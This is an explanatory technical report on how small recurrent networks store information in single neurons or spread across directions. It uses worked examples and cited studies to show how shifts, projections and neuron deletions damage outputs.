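# Concentrated and distributed representations in small recurrent networks, and how much one perturbation can damage them

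## Neurons, directions and what it means to concentrate information

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. This summary, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and must contain everything the network will later need from earlier in the sequence. Two networks can do a task equally well even if one keeps this information in two or three neurons and the other spreads it over all of them. The difference matters when someone interferes with a network to find out how it works or how much damage it can tolerate. Switching off one neuron can ruin a network that relies on that neuron but barely affect one that spreads the information widely, while a small coordinated change to every neuron at once can do the opposite.

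### The network, and why people study small ones

In its simplest form the network updates its hidden state by the rule

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

where h_t is the hidden state at time step t and x_t is the current input. The matrix U holds the weights from the inputs to the neurons, W holds the weights from the neurons to one another, and b gives each neuron a constant offset. The function tanh squeezes each neuron's total into the range between −1 and 1, one neuron at a time. A linear readout then produces the output, y_t = r · h_t, which is a weighted sum of the activations. The weight vector r is the readout direction. Variants keep this skeleton. Some replace tanh with ReLU, which passes positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and gated networks add multiplications that control how much of the old state survives each step.

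Researchers can inspect every weight and hidden state in a small network and run experiments that would be impractical on a larger one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small gated recurrent networks on running parity, the task of reporting whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They then tested every possible set of hidden neurons to see whether it carried the answer. For each test, they ran the network on one sequence, replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from a donor sequence, and let the network continue. If its output then followed the donor sequence's parity, the chosen neurons carried the answer. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but they differed in the size of the smallest set that passed the test at least 90% of the time. It had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, differences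 that could not be inferred from accuracy.

Such a network can be hard to understand even with full access to it. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. They perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC requires an explanation of a network to yield an estimate of its accuracy by deduction from the weights, without running the network on samples. For a recurrent network with two neurons and 10 parameters, ARC did this by going through the linear pieces of the output function one by one. It derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has four neurons and 32 parameters.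 The next one it worked on seriously has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. ARC could say what five of the neurons compute, but most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC could not derive an adequate estimate of the model's 95.3% accuracy from this partial account.

### Directions and principal components

We can think of the hidden state as a point in space. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) compares the space for a network of three neurons to a bedroom. The first neuron's activity is the position along the bed from head to foot, the second's is the position from left to right, and the third's is the height above the bed. As the network runs, the point moves around the room. The same picture applies to a network of 100 neurons, except that the room has 100 dimensions.

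A direction is a unit vector in the space of hidden states. The component of the hidden state h along a direction d is d · h, a weighted sum of all the activations. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. Most directions mix many neurons.

In ARC's 16-neuron network, after a harmless rescaling, neuron 2 holds approximately the largest input before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it (both with a floor at zero). Their sum holds the largest input so far, which neither neuron holds alone. Up to a constant, this sum is the component of the hidden state along a direction that weights both neurons equally. The network's weights copy exactly this sum into neuron 2 at the next step. A researcher could therefore find the "maximum so far" by looking for a direction, but not by looking for a single neuron.

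We can also describe the usual interventions in terms of directions. A shift adds a multiple of d to the hidden state, giving h + c d. Projecting out d removes the component along it, giving h − (d · h) d. Deleting a neuron, meaning setting its activation to zero, is the same as projecting out that neuron's axis.

There are infinitely many oblique directions, and principal component analysis chooses among them by variance. It takes the hidden states recorded over many inputs, subtracts each neuron's average activity and computes the covariance matrix C, whose entry C_ij measures how much neurons i and j vary together. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components. They are orthogonal, and each one's eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activity along it. The top component is the direction along which the hidden state varies most.

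### Localist and distributed codes

Localist models gave each node one meaning, such as "subject" or "agent", so anyone could interpret the network by looking at its nodes. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued instead that all neurons store information together, with each neuron taking part in many concepts. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes this as the prevailing view among neuroscientists, but acknowledges that some individual artificial neurons do seem to stand for specific concepts. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) argues against localist models of language. A sentence can contain several subjects, so the modeller has to decide in advance how many subject nodes to supply, and has to assume that "subject" is the right category. Distributed representations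 were harder to interpret, and Elman reports a tendency to treat "distributed" as another word for "unanalyzable".

Elman's own network was an early answer to that complaint. It had 70 hidden neurons and a vocabulary of 23 items, and it predicted the next word in sentences with nested relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To get the verb right, the network has to remember across the relative clause whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman saw no reason to expect any single neuron to line up with such a distinction. He defined a distributed representation as one in which the dimensions along which the activity varies "cut across" the individual neurons, so he looked at principal components instead. Along the second component, the paths for singular and plural subjects separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the relative clause, and merged once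 the main verb had arrived and the number no longer mattered. The memory involved many neurons, but one direction displayed it well. Elman did not push the state along that component or remove it, so his plots show that the information could be read from that direction, but not how far the network's predictions depended on it.

Elman's definition includes two meanings of "distributed" that people tend to confuse. Information can spread over neurons, or it can spread over directions. It can also spread over time, if neurons pass it to one another as the sequence proceeds. Distinguishing the first two meanings requires counting neurons and directions separately.

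### Counting neurons and counting directions

The same formula does both jobs. Given a list of non-negative contributions a_1, …, a_n, the participation ratio is

(a_1 + … + a_n)² / (a_1² + … + a_n²).

If k of the contributions are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. When the nonzero contributions are unequal, it acts as a soft count. For example, contributions of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, which seems a fair description of one large contribution and two small ones. Some authors divide the ratio by n, so that it runs from 1/n to 1 instead of from 1 to n.

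To count neurons, let a_j be the contribution of neuron j, which can be measured in several ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) counted the neurons used in a hidden layer of 256, in feedforward networks (networks without recurrence) that learn addition modulo 31. Measured by the size of each neuron's outgoing weights, networks with standard training used 60% of the layer, an effective count of about 154 neurons. Multiplying those weights by each neuron's average activity gave 34%, or about 87 neurons. Removing each neuron and recording the average change in the correct answer's score gave 42%, or about 108. All three measures are valid, but the first has a weakness in ReLU networks, where doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the count without changing the computation. (ARC uses this freedom to tidy up its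 models before analysing them.) The activity-weighted count does not change under such rescaling.

The ratio can also measure how many neurons a single direction involves. For a unit vector v, the natural contributions are the squared entries, which add up to 1, so the ratio becomes 1/(v_1⁴ + … + v_n⁴). This equals the number of neurons if all entries have the same size, and 1 if one neuron makes up the whole direction. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) applies this measure to the direction in which small disturbances grow fastest in networks of spiking neurons.

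To count directions, one puts in the eigenvalues of the activity covariance:

(λ_1 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_n²).

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces this use of the ratio to Bell and Dean in 1970. The rank, which counts the nonzero eigenvalues, would be simpler, but *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that it is sensitive to small eigenvalues that one may want to ignore. The ratio counts straight directions, so activity that runs evenly round a ring scores 2, although a single number fixes the position on the ring. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) finds that the ratio differs between the neurons' summed inputs and their outputs in every nonlinear network. In this report, the hidden state is the output of tanh.

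### One value in a hundred neurons

Suppose a network of 100 neurons stores the value 1. In the single-neuron code, neuron 1 has activation 1 and the other 99 have activation 0. In the spread code, every neuron has activation 0.1. Both patterns are unit vectors, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the readout direction equals the stored pattern in each case, the single-neuron code gives an output of 1 × 1 = 1, and the spread code gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

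Deleting neuron 1 reduces the output of the single-neuron code to 0. In the spread code, it removes one of a hundred terms of 0.01, leaving an output of 0.99. Projecting out the stored pattern reduces the output to 0 in both codes, because the whole hidden state lies along that pattern.

| Intervention | Output, single-neuron code | Output, spread code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Delete neuron 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
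| Delete any other neuron | 1 | 0.99 |
| Project out the stored pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from neuron 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Subtract 0.1 from every neuron | 0.9 | 0 |

The last two rows are shifts of the same length, and each destroys one code and reduces the other's output by a tenth. The spread code withstands damage to one neuron but is vulnerable to a small shift shared by all neurons.

Even for deletion, the spread code's advantage is limited. When neurons are deleted at random, it makes the damage more predictable but does not reduce the average damage. If one neuron is deleted, the single-neuron code loses everything with probability 1/100 and otherwise loses nothing, so its average output is 0.99. The spread code's output is 0.99 every time. The averages also match for any other number of random deletions. Predictability matters a good deal if the network only has to keep its output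 above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the spread code survives the loss of any 49 neurons, whereas the single-neuron code has a 49% chance of failing when 49 neurons are deleted at random.

The spread code is a rotation of the single-neuron code. Rotating the linear readout and any intervention in the same way leaves the output unchanged. The update rule breaks this symmetry because tanh acts on each neuron separately. It leaves an activation of 0.1 almost unchanged, but its output always stays below 1. The example therefore describes only a single moment, before recurrence acts on the damage.

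The spread code also leaves room for other values, because a space of 100 dimensions has 99 more directions at right angles to the stored pattern, and each could hold one. Projecting out one pattern would leave the others unchanged, while deleting a neuron would slightly weaken every value whose pattern involves it. Bau describes experiments by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in which small trained networks with a nonlinearity stored more features than they had dimensions, provided each feature was rarely active. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so removing one also removes part of others.

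### Few neurons imply few directions, but not the reverse

The direction count depends on variance, and a constant has none, so suppose the stored value in the example varies from trial to trial with variance 1. In the single-neuron code, only neuron 1 varies, so both counts are 1. In the spread code, each of the 100 neurons has variance 0.01, so the neuron count is 100. But the neurons all vary together along one line, so the covariance matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the direction count is 1.

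The result above depends on centring the data in the usual way, by subtracting each neuron's average over trials. One can instead subtract the average over all neurons on each trial, which *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* treats as a separate measure. In the spread code every neuron has the same activation, so this second subtraction would erase the stored value.

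The reason the two counts come apart is visible in a rewriting of the direction count that Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, use for large random networks. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the neurons' variances, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries of C. Hence

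direction count = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances + sum of squared covariances between different neurons).

Without the covariance term this would be the neuron count, with each neuron's variance as its contribution. The extra term can only enlarge the denominator. So the direction count never exceeds the neuron count, and the two agree only if the neurons are uncorrelated. If activity varies in just three neurons, it can fill at most three directions. If it varies in a hundred, it may fill a hundred directions or one, depending on how strongly the neurons move together. (The inequality needs the contributions to be variances. A count from outgoing weights, like the 154 above, need not respect it.)

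Nobody can therefore determine the number of directions by examining neurons one at a time. Clark and colleagues found that, in their model, changing the number of dominant components in the connections altered the dimension of the activity but left the typical activity of single neurons exactly as it was.

Both counts, when computed from activity, measure where the hidden state varies, and a network may vary a great deal in ways its task does not need. Elman found the depth of nested clauses in a plot of the first and eleventh principal components, even though the eleventh ranks well below the first in variance. Whether a direction matters for the task depends on its output sensitivity, which is how much a small shift along it changes the later output. In a recurrent network, that depends on how the shift changes over the following time steps.

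## How a change along one direction travels through a recurrent network

A change to the hidden state at one time step goes through the update rule at every later step. Each pass can shrink, preserve or enlarge the change, so a small change may do more damage than a large one. A short calculation gives the exact effect on the output of a linear network, and approximates the effect for a tanh network if the change is small.

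### Three interventions, once or at every step

Write v for a unit vector, ε for the size of a shift and μ for the average hidden state over many inputs. In this notation a shift gives h + εv, and projecting out gives h − (v · h)v. A third intervention, replacing by the mean, sets the component along v to its average, v · μ, instead of to zero:

h − (v · (h − μ))v.

Replacing by the mean differs from projecting out whenever the mean activation along the direction, v · μ, is not zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 when the network stores one value and 0.7 when it stores another, and the two are equally common. Deleting the neuron, which projects out its direction, sets its activation to 0, far from anything the other neurons normally receive from it. Replacing by the mean sets it to 0.8, which removes the distinction between the two values and changes little else. Projecting out is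 the same as replacing by the mean and then shifting by −(v · μ), so an experiment that deletes this neuron measures the combined effect of losing the information and shifting the activation by −0.8.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares zero and the mean with two other replacements, a value from an independently drawn input and the constant that harms performance least. It computes means separately for each position in the text. The equivalent in a recurrent network is a separate μ for each time step, since the average hidden state can change over the sequence.

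Each intervention can be one-time or sustained. A one-time intervention changes h_t at a single step, after which the remaining activity can restore the component along v. A sustained intervention repeats the change at every step, which in effect creates a different network. For example, projecting out a neuron's axis at every step is the same as cutting all its outgoing connections. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method for erasing a concept from a network's activations, including a version that intervenes at every layer of a language model. This version fits each layer's erasure after applying the erasures to earlier layers, because those change the states that later layers receive. Erasures fitted on the undamaged model and applied all at once may miss part of the concept.

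### What a change does to a later output

Leave out the tanh, so that h_{t+1} = W h_t between inputs. If the readout happens n steps after time t, the output is r · (Wⁿ h_t). Moving the matrices to the other side of the product gives

y = q · h_t, with q = (Wᵀ)ⁿ r,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector q is the output sensitivity at time t. At the moment of readout it equals the readout direction, and each step further back multiplies it by Wᵀ once more. (Later inputs add their own term to y, but an intervention on h_t does not alter that term.) Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, use this vector, which they call the adjoint, to study networks that must reproduce a number after a delay.

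The effect of each intervention follows by substitution. Shifting h by ε along v changes the output by ε(q · v). Projecting out v subtracts (q · v)(v · h) from the output, and replacing the component along v with its mean subtracts (q · v)(v · (h − μ)).

The removal formula multiplies how strongly the output responds to v by how much activity lies along v. If the output is very sensitive to a direction that carries no activity, projecting out that direction does nothing, but a small shift along it does great damage. If q · v is zero, shifting the activity along v or removing v has no effect on this output, even if most of the network's activity lies along v.

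Now take n orthogonal unit vectors v_1, …, v_n in a network of n neurons, and project out each one separately. The losses add up to

(q · v_1)(v_1 · h) + … + (q · v_n)(v_n · h) = q · h = y.

The average loss is therefore y/n for every such set of directions. This generalizes the earlier observation that spreading a value over many neurons does not change the average damage from a random deletion. The individual losses can differ widely and need not have the same sign. For example, with h = (3, −2) and q = (1, 1), the output is 1. Deleting neuron 1 changes the output to −2, a loss of 3, and deleting neuron 2 changes it to 3, a loss of −2.

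Removing one direction from h can always erase a single-number output, however the code is spread. If v points along q, so that v = q/|q|, then q · v = |q| and v · h = y/|q|, and the loss is exactly y. In a linear network q does not depend on h, so the same direction works for every stored value. But the output sensitivity q changes from step to step, so a direction whose removal erases the output at one step may be irrelevant at the next. A network with several outputs has a separate q for each, so removing one of these directions may leave the other outputs intact.

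A random direction is rarely close to q. In 100 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.1 along any given direction, so a random shift does about a tenth of the damage of the worst shift of the same length. A network that withstands random shifts may therefore still be vulnerable to a shift along q.

The less activity a linear network uses to hold a given value, the higher its minimum output sensitivity. While the network receives no input, q · h equals the final output at every step, and |q||h| can never be smaller than |q · h|. If the output is to be 1 and the activity during the delay has length 0.01, the output sensitivity must have a length of at least 100. Qian and Pehlevan derive from this a limit on how far a network can reduce both its activity and its sensitivity to noise.

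### When projecting out erases a distinction

Projecting out v moves every state parallel to v until its component along v is zero. Two states therefore end up at the same point exactly when their difference is parallel to v. Given the same inputs, they then stay identical, however nonlinear the network is, because the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the input. Replacing the component along v with its mean merges the same pairs. A shift moves all states by the same amount, so it merges none of them, although a nonlinear network may bring some together afterwards.

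If a network has exactly one hidden state for each value of a two-valued variable, projecting out the single direction between the two states erases the variable, even if they differ in every neuron. In practice, each value usually corresponds to a cloud of states, because the hidden state also reflects other things. Removing one direction can then merge the centres of the two clouds without merging the clouds. *LEACE* proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all values have the same average state. A later nonlinear step might still separate clouds that share a centre but differ in shape.

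For a variable with many values, the number of directions that must be removed to erase it depends on how its states are arranged. If they lie on a straight line, removing one direction is enough, as with a two-valued variable, because all the differences between them are parallel. If four states lie at the corners of a square, projecting out the direction of one side merges them into two pairs, and a second direction must be removed to merge all four. If the states for k values point in unrelated directions, erasing the variable takes k − 1 directions. Some variables, such as position on a ring, cannot be erased by removing any single direction.

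In tests on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, *LEACE* erased part of speech, which has 18 categories, by removing 17 dimensions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used an older method to test whether a language model uses a property. It trained a linear classifier to detect the property, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated the process with a new classifier on what remained. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, but a classifier could still detect part of speech better than by guessing the most common category. Erasing part of speech affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also found that the repeated projections alter unrelated information, so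 removing hundreds of directions reveals little about the effect of the relevant one.

A network may also encode a variable along different directions in different contexts. If the variable's two values differ along v in one context and along an orthogonal direction in another, projecting out v erases the variable only in the first context. If they differ along v in both contexts but with opposite signs, projecting out v erases the variable in both, while a shift along v pushes the network towards a different value in each.

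### Three memories worked by hand

The simplest memory is one neuron that feeds its own activation back with weight 1, so that h_{t+1} = h_t. Here it stores the value 1, and the output equals its activation. The output sensitivity is 1 at every step, so a shift of 0.1 at any time moves the output by 0.1, and nothing corrects it afterwards. One-time and sustained deletion both leave the output at 0, because no other neuron holds a copy of the value.

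This loop holds its value only if the weight is exactly 1. With a weight of 0.9, a stored value of 1 shrinks to 0.12 in twenty steps, and with 1.1 it grows to 6.7. Seung (1996) proposed in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* that the brain remembers horizontal eye position with precisely tuned positive feedback of this kind, though in a network of many neurons.

Suppose two such loops run in parallel, each storing 1, and the readout averages them. The hidden state is (1, 1), the output is 1, and the output sensitivity is (0.5, 0.5). Deleting one neuron removes 0.5 × 1 from the output and leaves 0.5. The hidden state lies entirely along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The activity along this direction is √2 and the output's sensitivity to it is 1/√2, so projecting it out removes 1 and leaves 0. The remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, carries no activity, and the output does not respond to it. The losses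 sum to 1 in both cases, with 0.5 + 0.5 for the neurons and 1 + 0 for the directions.

Deleting one loop lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, which leaves the network more vulnerable to further damage. A disturbance that lowers the output by 0.6 leaves the intact network at 0.4, with the right sign, but takes the damaged one to −0.1. If the task requires only the sign of the stored value, accuracy without such a disturbance doesn't reveal this vulnerability, because 0.5 and 1 have the same sign. An experimenter who records only that accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second loop was a complete backup.

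The two loops above do not interact. Suppose instead that each neuron takes the average of both at every step. The undamaged network has the same hidden state and output as before. After a one-time deletion of neuron 1, the state is (0, 1), and one step later it is (0.5, 0.5), where it stays. But if the deletion is sustained, neuron 2 keeps averaging its own activation with a zero, and the output falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The output falls more slowly in a network of 100 neurons that all take the average of the whole group. Deleting one neuron once lowers the output by 1%. Deleting it at every step removes 1% of what remains each time, leaving 37% after 100 steps, whereas 100 separate loops would have lost 1% in total. The two networks have identical activity when undamaged, spread equally over neurons, so measuring that activity could not have revealed the difference.

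The third memory is a chain of four neurons. Each neuron doubles its activation, passes it to the next, and retains none of it. The signal enters the first neuron as 1/8 and reaches the next three as 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The readout is the last neuron's activation at the fourth step.

When the signal enters, the output sensitivity is 8 for the first link and 0 for the others. One step later it is 4 for the second link, then 2 for the third and finally 1 for the fourth. At each step, the product of sensitivity and activity is 1 for the link carrying the signal. The squared activities are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so the first link accounts for 1/85 of their sum and the last for 64/85. But a shift of 0.1 to the first link as the signal enters moves the output by 0.8, while the same shift to the last link when the signal arrives there moves it by only 0.1. Ranking the links by variance would therefore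 reverse their order by sensitivity.

Deleting any link at every step makes the output 0, because the signal has no other route. Deleting a link for only one step has the same effect if that link holds the signal at that step, and otherwise has no effect. The participation ratio of the summed squared activities is about 1.7, so using it as an effective count of the links in use would give fewer than two, even though all four are necessary.

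| | One loop | Two averaged loops | Doubling chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output after a shift of 0.1 to one neuron as the signal enters | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 (first link) |
| Output after sustained deletion of one neuron | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output after projecting out q once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chain's fragility depends on whether the disturbance is measured in absolute terms or relative to the signal. A shift of 0.1 is 80% of the signal in the first link and 10% in the last. Noise of a fixed size therefore does the most harm at the start, while noise that grew in proportion to the signal would do the same harm everywhere along the chain.

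Sustained shifts also affect the memories differently. In a linear network, the effects of the shifts at each step add up, so the output moves by ε times the sum of q · v over the steps. Adding 0.1 at each of four steps moves the output by 0.4 if it is added to the single loop, and by 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5 if it is added to every link of the chain.

The eigenvalues of the chain's weight matrix are all zero, so they show that any signal has left the chain after four steps but not that it grows eightfold on the way. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) calls this growth transient amplification and notes that normal networks, whose weight matrices have orthogonal eigenvectors, cannot produce it. In a normal network with no eigenvalue larger than 1 in magnitude, a shift never grows. According to *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*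 (2019), an amplifying chain retains the maximum possible information about an input for as many steps as it has links, then loses all of it.

A link in a chain can be a pattern of activity across many neurons instead of a single neuron. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that a recurrent network can work as a chain even if its connections do not form one, by passing activity through a sequence of network states. If each link were a direction spread evenly over 100 neurons, keeping one neuron deleted would weaken the signal by roughly 1% per step, but projecting out any one link at every step would reduce the output to 0. Training can produce either a loop or a chain, depending on what it penalises.

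### What nonlinear recurrence does to a shift

With tanh back in the update rule, q becomes the gradient of the later output with respect to the present hidden state. To go back one step, we multiply each neuron's entry in q by the slope of tanh, then multiply by Wᵀ as before. The slope is 1 minus the square of that neuron's activation at the later step, so a neuron at 0.1 passes on 99% of a small change in its input, while one at 0.99 passes on about 2%. The gradient now depends on the hidden state, so it describes only small shifts. Projecting out a direction can change the hidden state a lot, in which case the removal formula may be badly wrong.

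A single neuron with the rule h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t) has two stable states, at about 0.96 and −0.96, so it can store one of two values. If a perturbation lowers its activation from the upper state by 0.1, the error shrinks to 0.02 after one step and to less than 0.004 after two. The neuron also recovers from a shift of −0.9, in about seven steps. A shift of −1 takes it just past zero, and it then settles permanently in the wrong state. With separate stable states, the neuron therefore recovers from a shift toward the other state only if the shift is below a threshold.

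Deleting this neuron once sets it to exactly 0, on the boundary between its two states, where even slight noise determines which state it moves to. The network cannot restore the original value, because the neuron ends up at 0 whichever state it was in.

Stable states also keep the damage to a group slight until enough neurons are deleted, and then the memory fails completely. Suppose each of 100 neurons computes tanh of twice the group's average activation. Sustained deletion of one neuron reduces the feedback factor from 2 to 1.98, and the others settle slightly below their previous level, whereas the linear group lost 1% at every step. With 40 neurons deleted, the rest settle at about 0.66. With 50 deleted, the factor is 1 and the memory fades to zero.

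Such a memory is robust because it stores few values. *An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory* describes the dilemma for a neuron with positive feedback. Linear feedback must exactly cancel the neuron's natural decay. With typical nonlinear feedback, activity falls back to baseline after a weak stimulus and climbs away from it after a stronger one. The feedback that corrects a small error would also erase a small difference between two stored values.

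A line of stable states preserves those differences, so it also preserves errors. For example, in the two coupled linear neurons above, any state (a, a) persists. If neuron 1 is shifted by 0.2 from the state (1, 1), the state becomes (1.2, 1) and then (1.1, 1.1). The network removes the part of the shift across the line but keeps the part along it indefinitely. Seung describes the neural activity for eye position as an attractive line of this sort.

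Repeated noise along the line makes the stored value drift. In the network model of *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision*, the error at the end of the delay was smaller in larger networks, because they had less noise along the attractor. Size can help because the average of n full-strength loops has √n times less independent noise than a single loop, though averaging doesn't reduce noise common to all the neurons. This benefit depends on the extra activity that comes from adding full-strength loops. The spread code from the earlier example, with an activation of 0.1 in each of 100 neurons, passes as much independent noise to the output as a single neuron with activation 1.

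Storing a memory at an attractor does not guarantee robustness to noise. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* compared networks that store memories directly at fixed points with networks whose activity drifts slowly towards a fixed point during the delay. The fixed-point networks still performed correctly at five times the usual delay, while the drifting networks forgot once the delay exceeded twice its usual length. Yet the drifting networks were considerably more robust to noise, which the paper calls paradoxical. Recovery can also be specific to a direction. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) describe some networks that develop negative feedback, which suppresses noise along the output direction.

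Larger systems show the same dependence on direction and timing. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) studied models that repeatedly apply the same computation to their state, and shifted that state by one ten-thousandth of its length. In one type of model that had finished its computation, shifts along one particular direction grew by a median factor of 6.58 in a single step. After 16 steps, the median shift was 1.91 times its original size, and 42% of the shifts were smaller than at the start. Random shifts of the same size shrank much more. When the computation was still under way, tiny shifts grew until they were about as large as the state itself.

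An attractor can also be a cycle that the hidden state repeats. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) perturbed the hidden states of networks that choose actions in simulated environments. In most environments the activity returned to the same cycle, but in two of them, Bossfight and Bigfish, it could wander for a long time first. Both require constant reactions to moving enemies or fish, which the paper suggests prevents a short, repeatable cycle from forming. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studied networks that hop at random between clusters of states. Changing the noise scattered the activity while it was inside a cluster but hardly affected a transition that had already begun.

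### Networks that return to their state clusters

In an earlier study, *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) showed recovery in small networks with discrete memories. They trained networks of 20 tanh neurons to add numbers in bases 2 and 4 and to recognise nine regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. During training they added noise to each neuron's input total, in proportion to the neuron's previous activation. The noise favours neurons that saturate. With an input total of 3, a neuron's activation is 0.995, and noise of −1 lowers it only to 0.964. With a total of 0.5, the same noise reverses the activation from 0.46 to −0.46. A penalty on the weights counteracted this saturation and silenced neurons that were not needed for the task.

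Only a few neurons were active in the trained networks, and they behaved almost like switches. For Tomita 3, a language that forbids an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's, four of the 20 neurons were active, always close to 1 or −1, and the hidden states formed eight compact clusters. The network for base 4 addition had six active neurons and 14 clusters. Each input symbol moved all the states in a cluster to the same next cluster, so the Tomita 3 network can be written as a machine with eight states. Merging equivalent states gave the minimal five-state machine for the language.

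Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested recovery by starting the networks in a known cluster, adding random noise of size 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 to the hidden state, and then feeding in symbols. Across all starting clusters and all five-symbol strings, the scatter around the expected cluster centres fell almost to zero within a few steps. The networks also performed well on strings of a million symbols, about 10,000 times longer than their training strings. On Tomita 3 they remained 100% accurate, while an LSTM, a common gated network, started to make mistakes after about 300,000 symbols.

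These perturbations were small. The active neurons sit near 1 or −1, so two different clusters are about 2 apart in at least one neuron, ten times the largest noise level. The experiment shows that the clusters attract nearby states, but it doesn't show how large a shift would send a network to the wrong cluster, or whether a network would still work if a neuron were deleted. In the addition network, only one neuron feeds back into the recurrent layer, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández infer that it holds the carry from one digit to the next. Deleting it would leave the network with no memory of earlier digits, even though the network recovers from small shifts to that neuron.

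## What deleting single neurons does

A single neuron rarely stands out in a recurrent network's weights as clearly as the carry neuron did in the addition network. Researchers therefore delete neurons and measure how much accuracy the network loses. The result depends on the value they substitute for each neuron's activation, which neurons they delete together, and which examples they test.

### Replacement values and deletion orders

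Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that it did significantly more damage in feedforward networks that classify images. The type of neuron may explain this. A ReLU neuron might output 0 for nine inputs in ten and 10 for the rest, which gives a mean of 1. Setting its output to 0 then changes nothing for most inputs, while setting it to 1 sends the later layers a value that the neuron never produces.

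The simplest experiment deletes one neuron at a time and restores it before deleting the next. This shows which neurons the network cannot do without, and Sager and colleagues used it to get one of their neuron counts for modular addition. But it cannot detect backups, because if two neurons hold copies of a value and either copy is enough, deleting only one has no effect and both look irrelevant.

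Cumulative deletion leaves each neuron out for good and plots accuracy against the fraction of neurons deleted. The normalized area under this curve is the network's deletion tolerance, which would be 1 if accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. The order of deletion determines what the curve measures:

- A random order, averaged over many repetitions, estimates the damage from failures that strike neurons regardless of what they do.
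- A ranked order starts with the neurons that score highest on some measure, such as the size of their weights. If accuracy falls no faster than in a random order, the measure does not pick out the neurons that matter.
- A worst-first order deletes whichever remaining neuron causes the greatest loss at each step, in search of the fewest deletions that break the network. Because it looks only one neuron ahead, it can still miss a pair of backups. Ruling those out requires testing every set, as He and colleagues did in their parity networks by replacing activations instead of deleting neurons.

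The order of deletion can change the deletion tolerance, as the two codes for one value in a hundred neurons show. Suppose the stored value is 1 or 0, equally often, and the network reports 1 if its output exceeds 0.5. Once deletions have lowered the output for a stored 1 to 0.5 or less, the network always reports 0 and is right half the time. In the spread code, this happens when 50 neurons are gone, whatever the order, so the tolerance is about 0.75. In the single-neuron code, it happens when neuron 1 is deleted, so accuracy averaged over random orders falls in a straight line from 100% to 50%, and the tolerance is again about 0.75. A worst-first order deletes neuron 1 immediately and gives a tolerance of about 0.5.

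These two codes therefore have about the same average over random orders, but the variation between orders distinguishes them. Single orders give anything from about 0.5 to 1 for the single-neuron code and always about 0.75 for the spread code.

### Deletion tolerance and generalization

Morcos and colleagues, who used only feedforward networks, deleted neurons in random order to study why some networks generalize to new examples and others do not. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data for image classifiers, so the networks could fit those labels only by memorizing them. They then set growing numbers of neurons to zero (whole feature maps in convolutional networks), using ten random orders for each network. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost their training accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to every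 neuron, so the difference was not confined to disturbances of single neurons.

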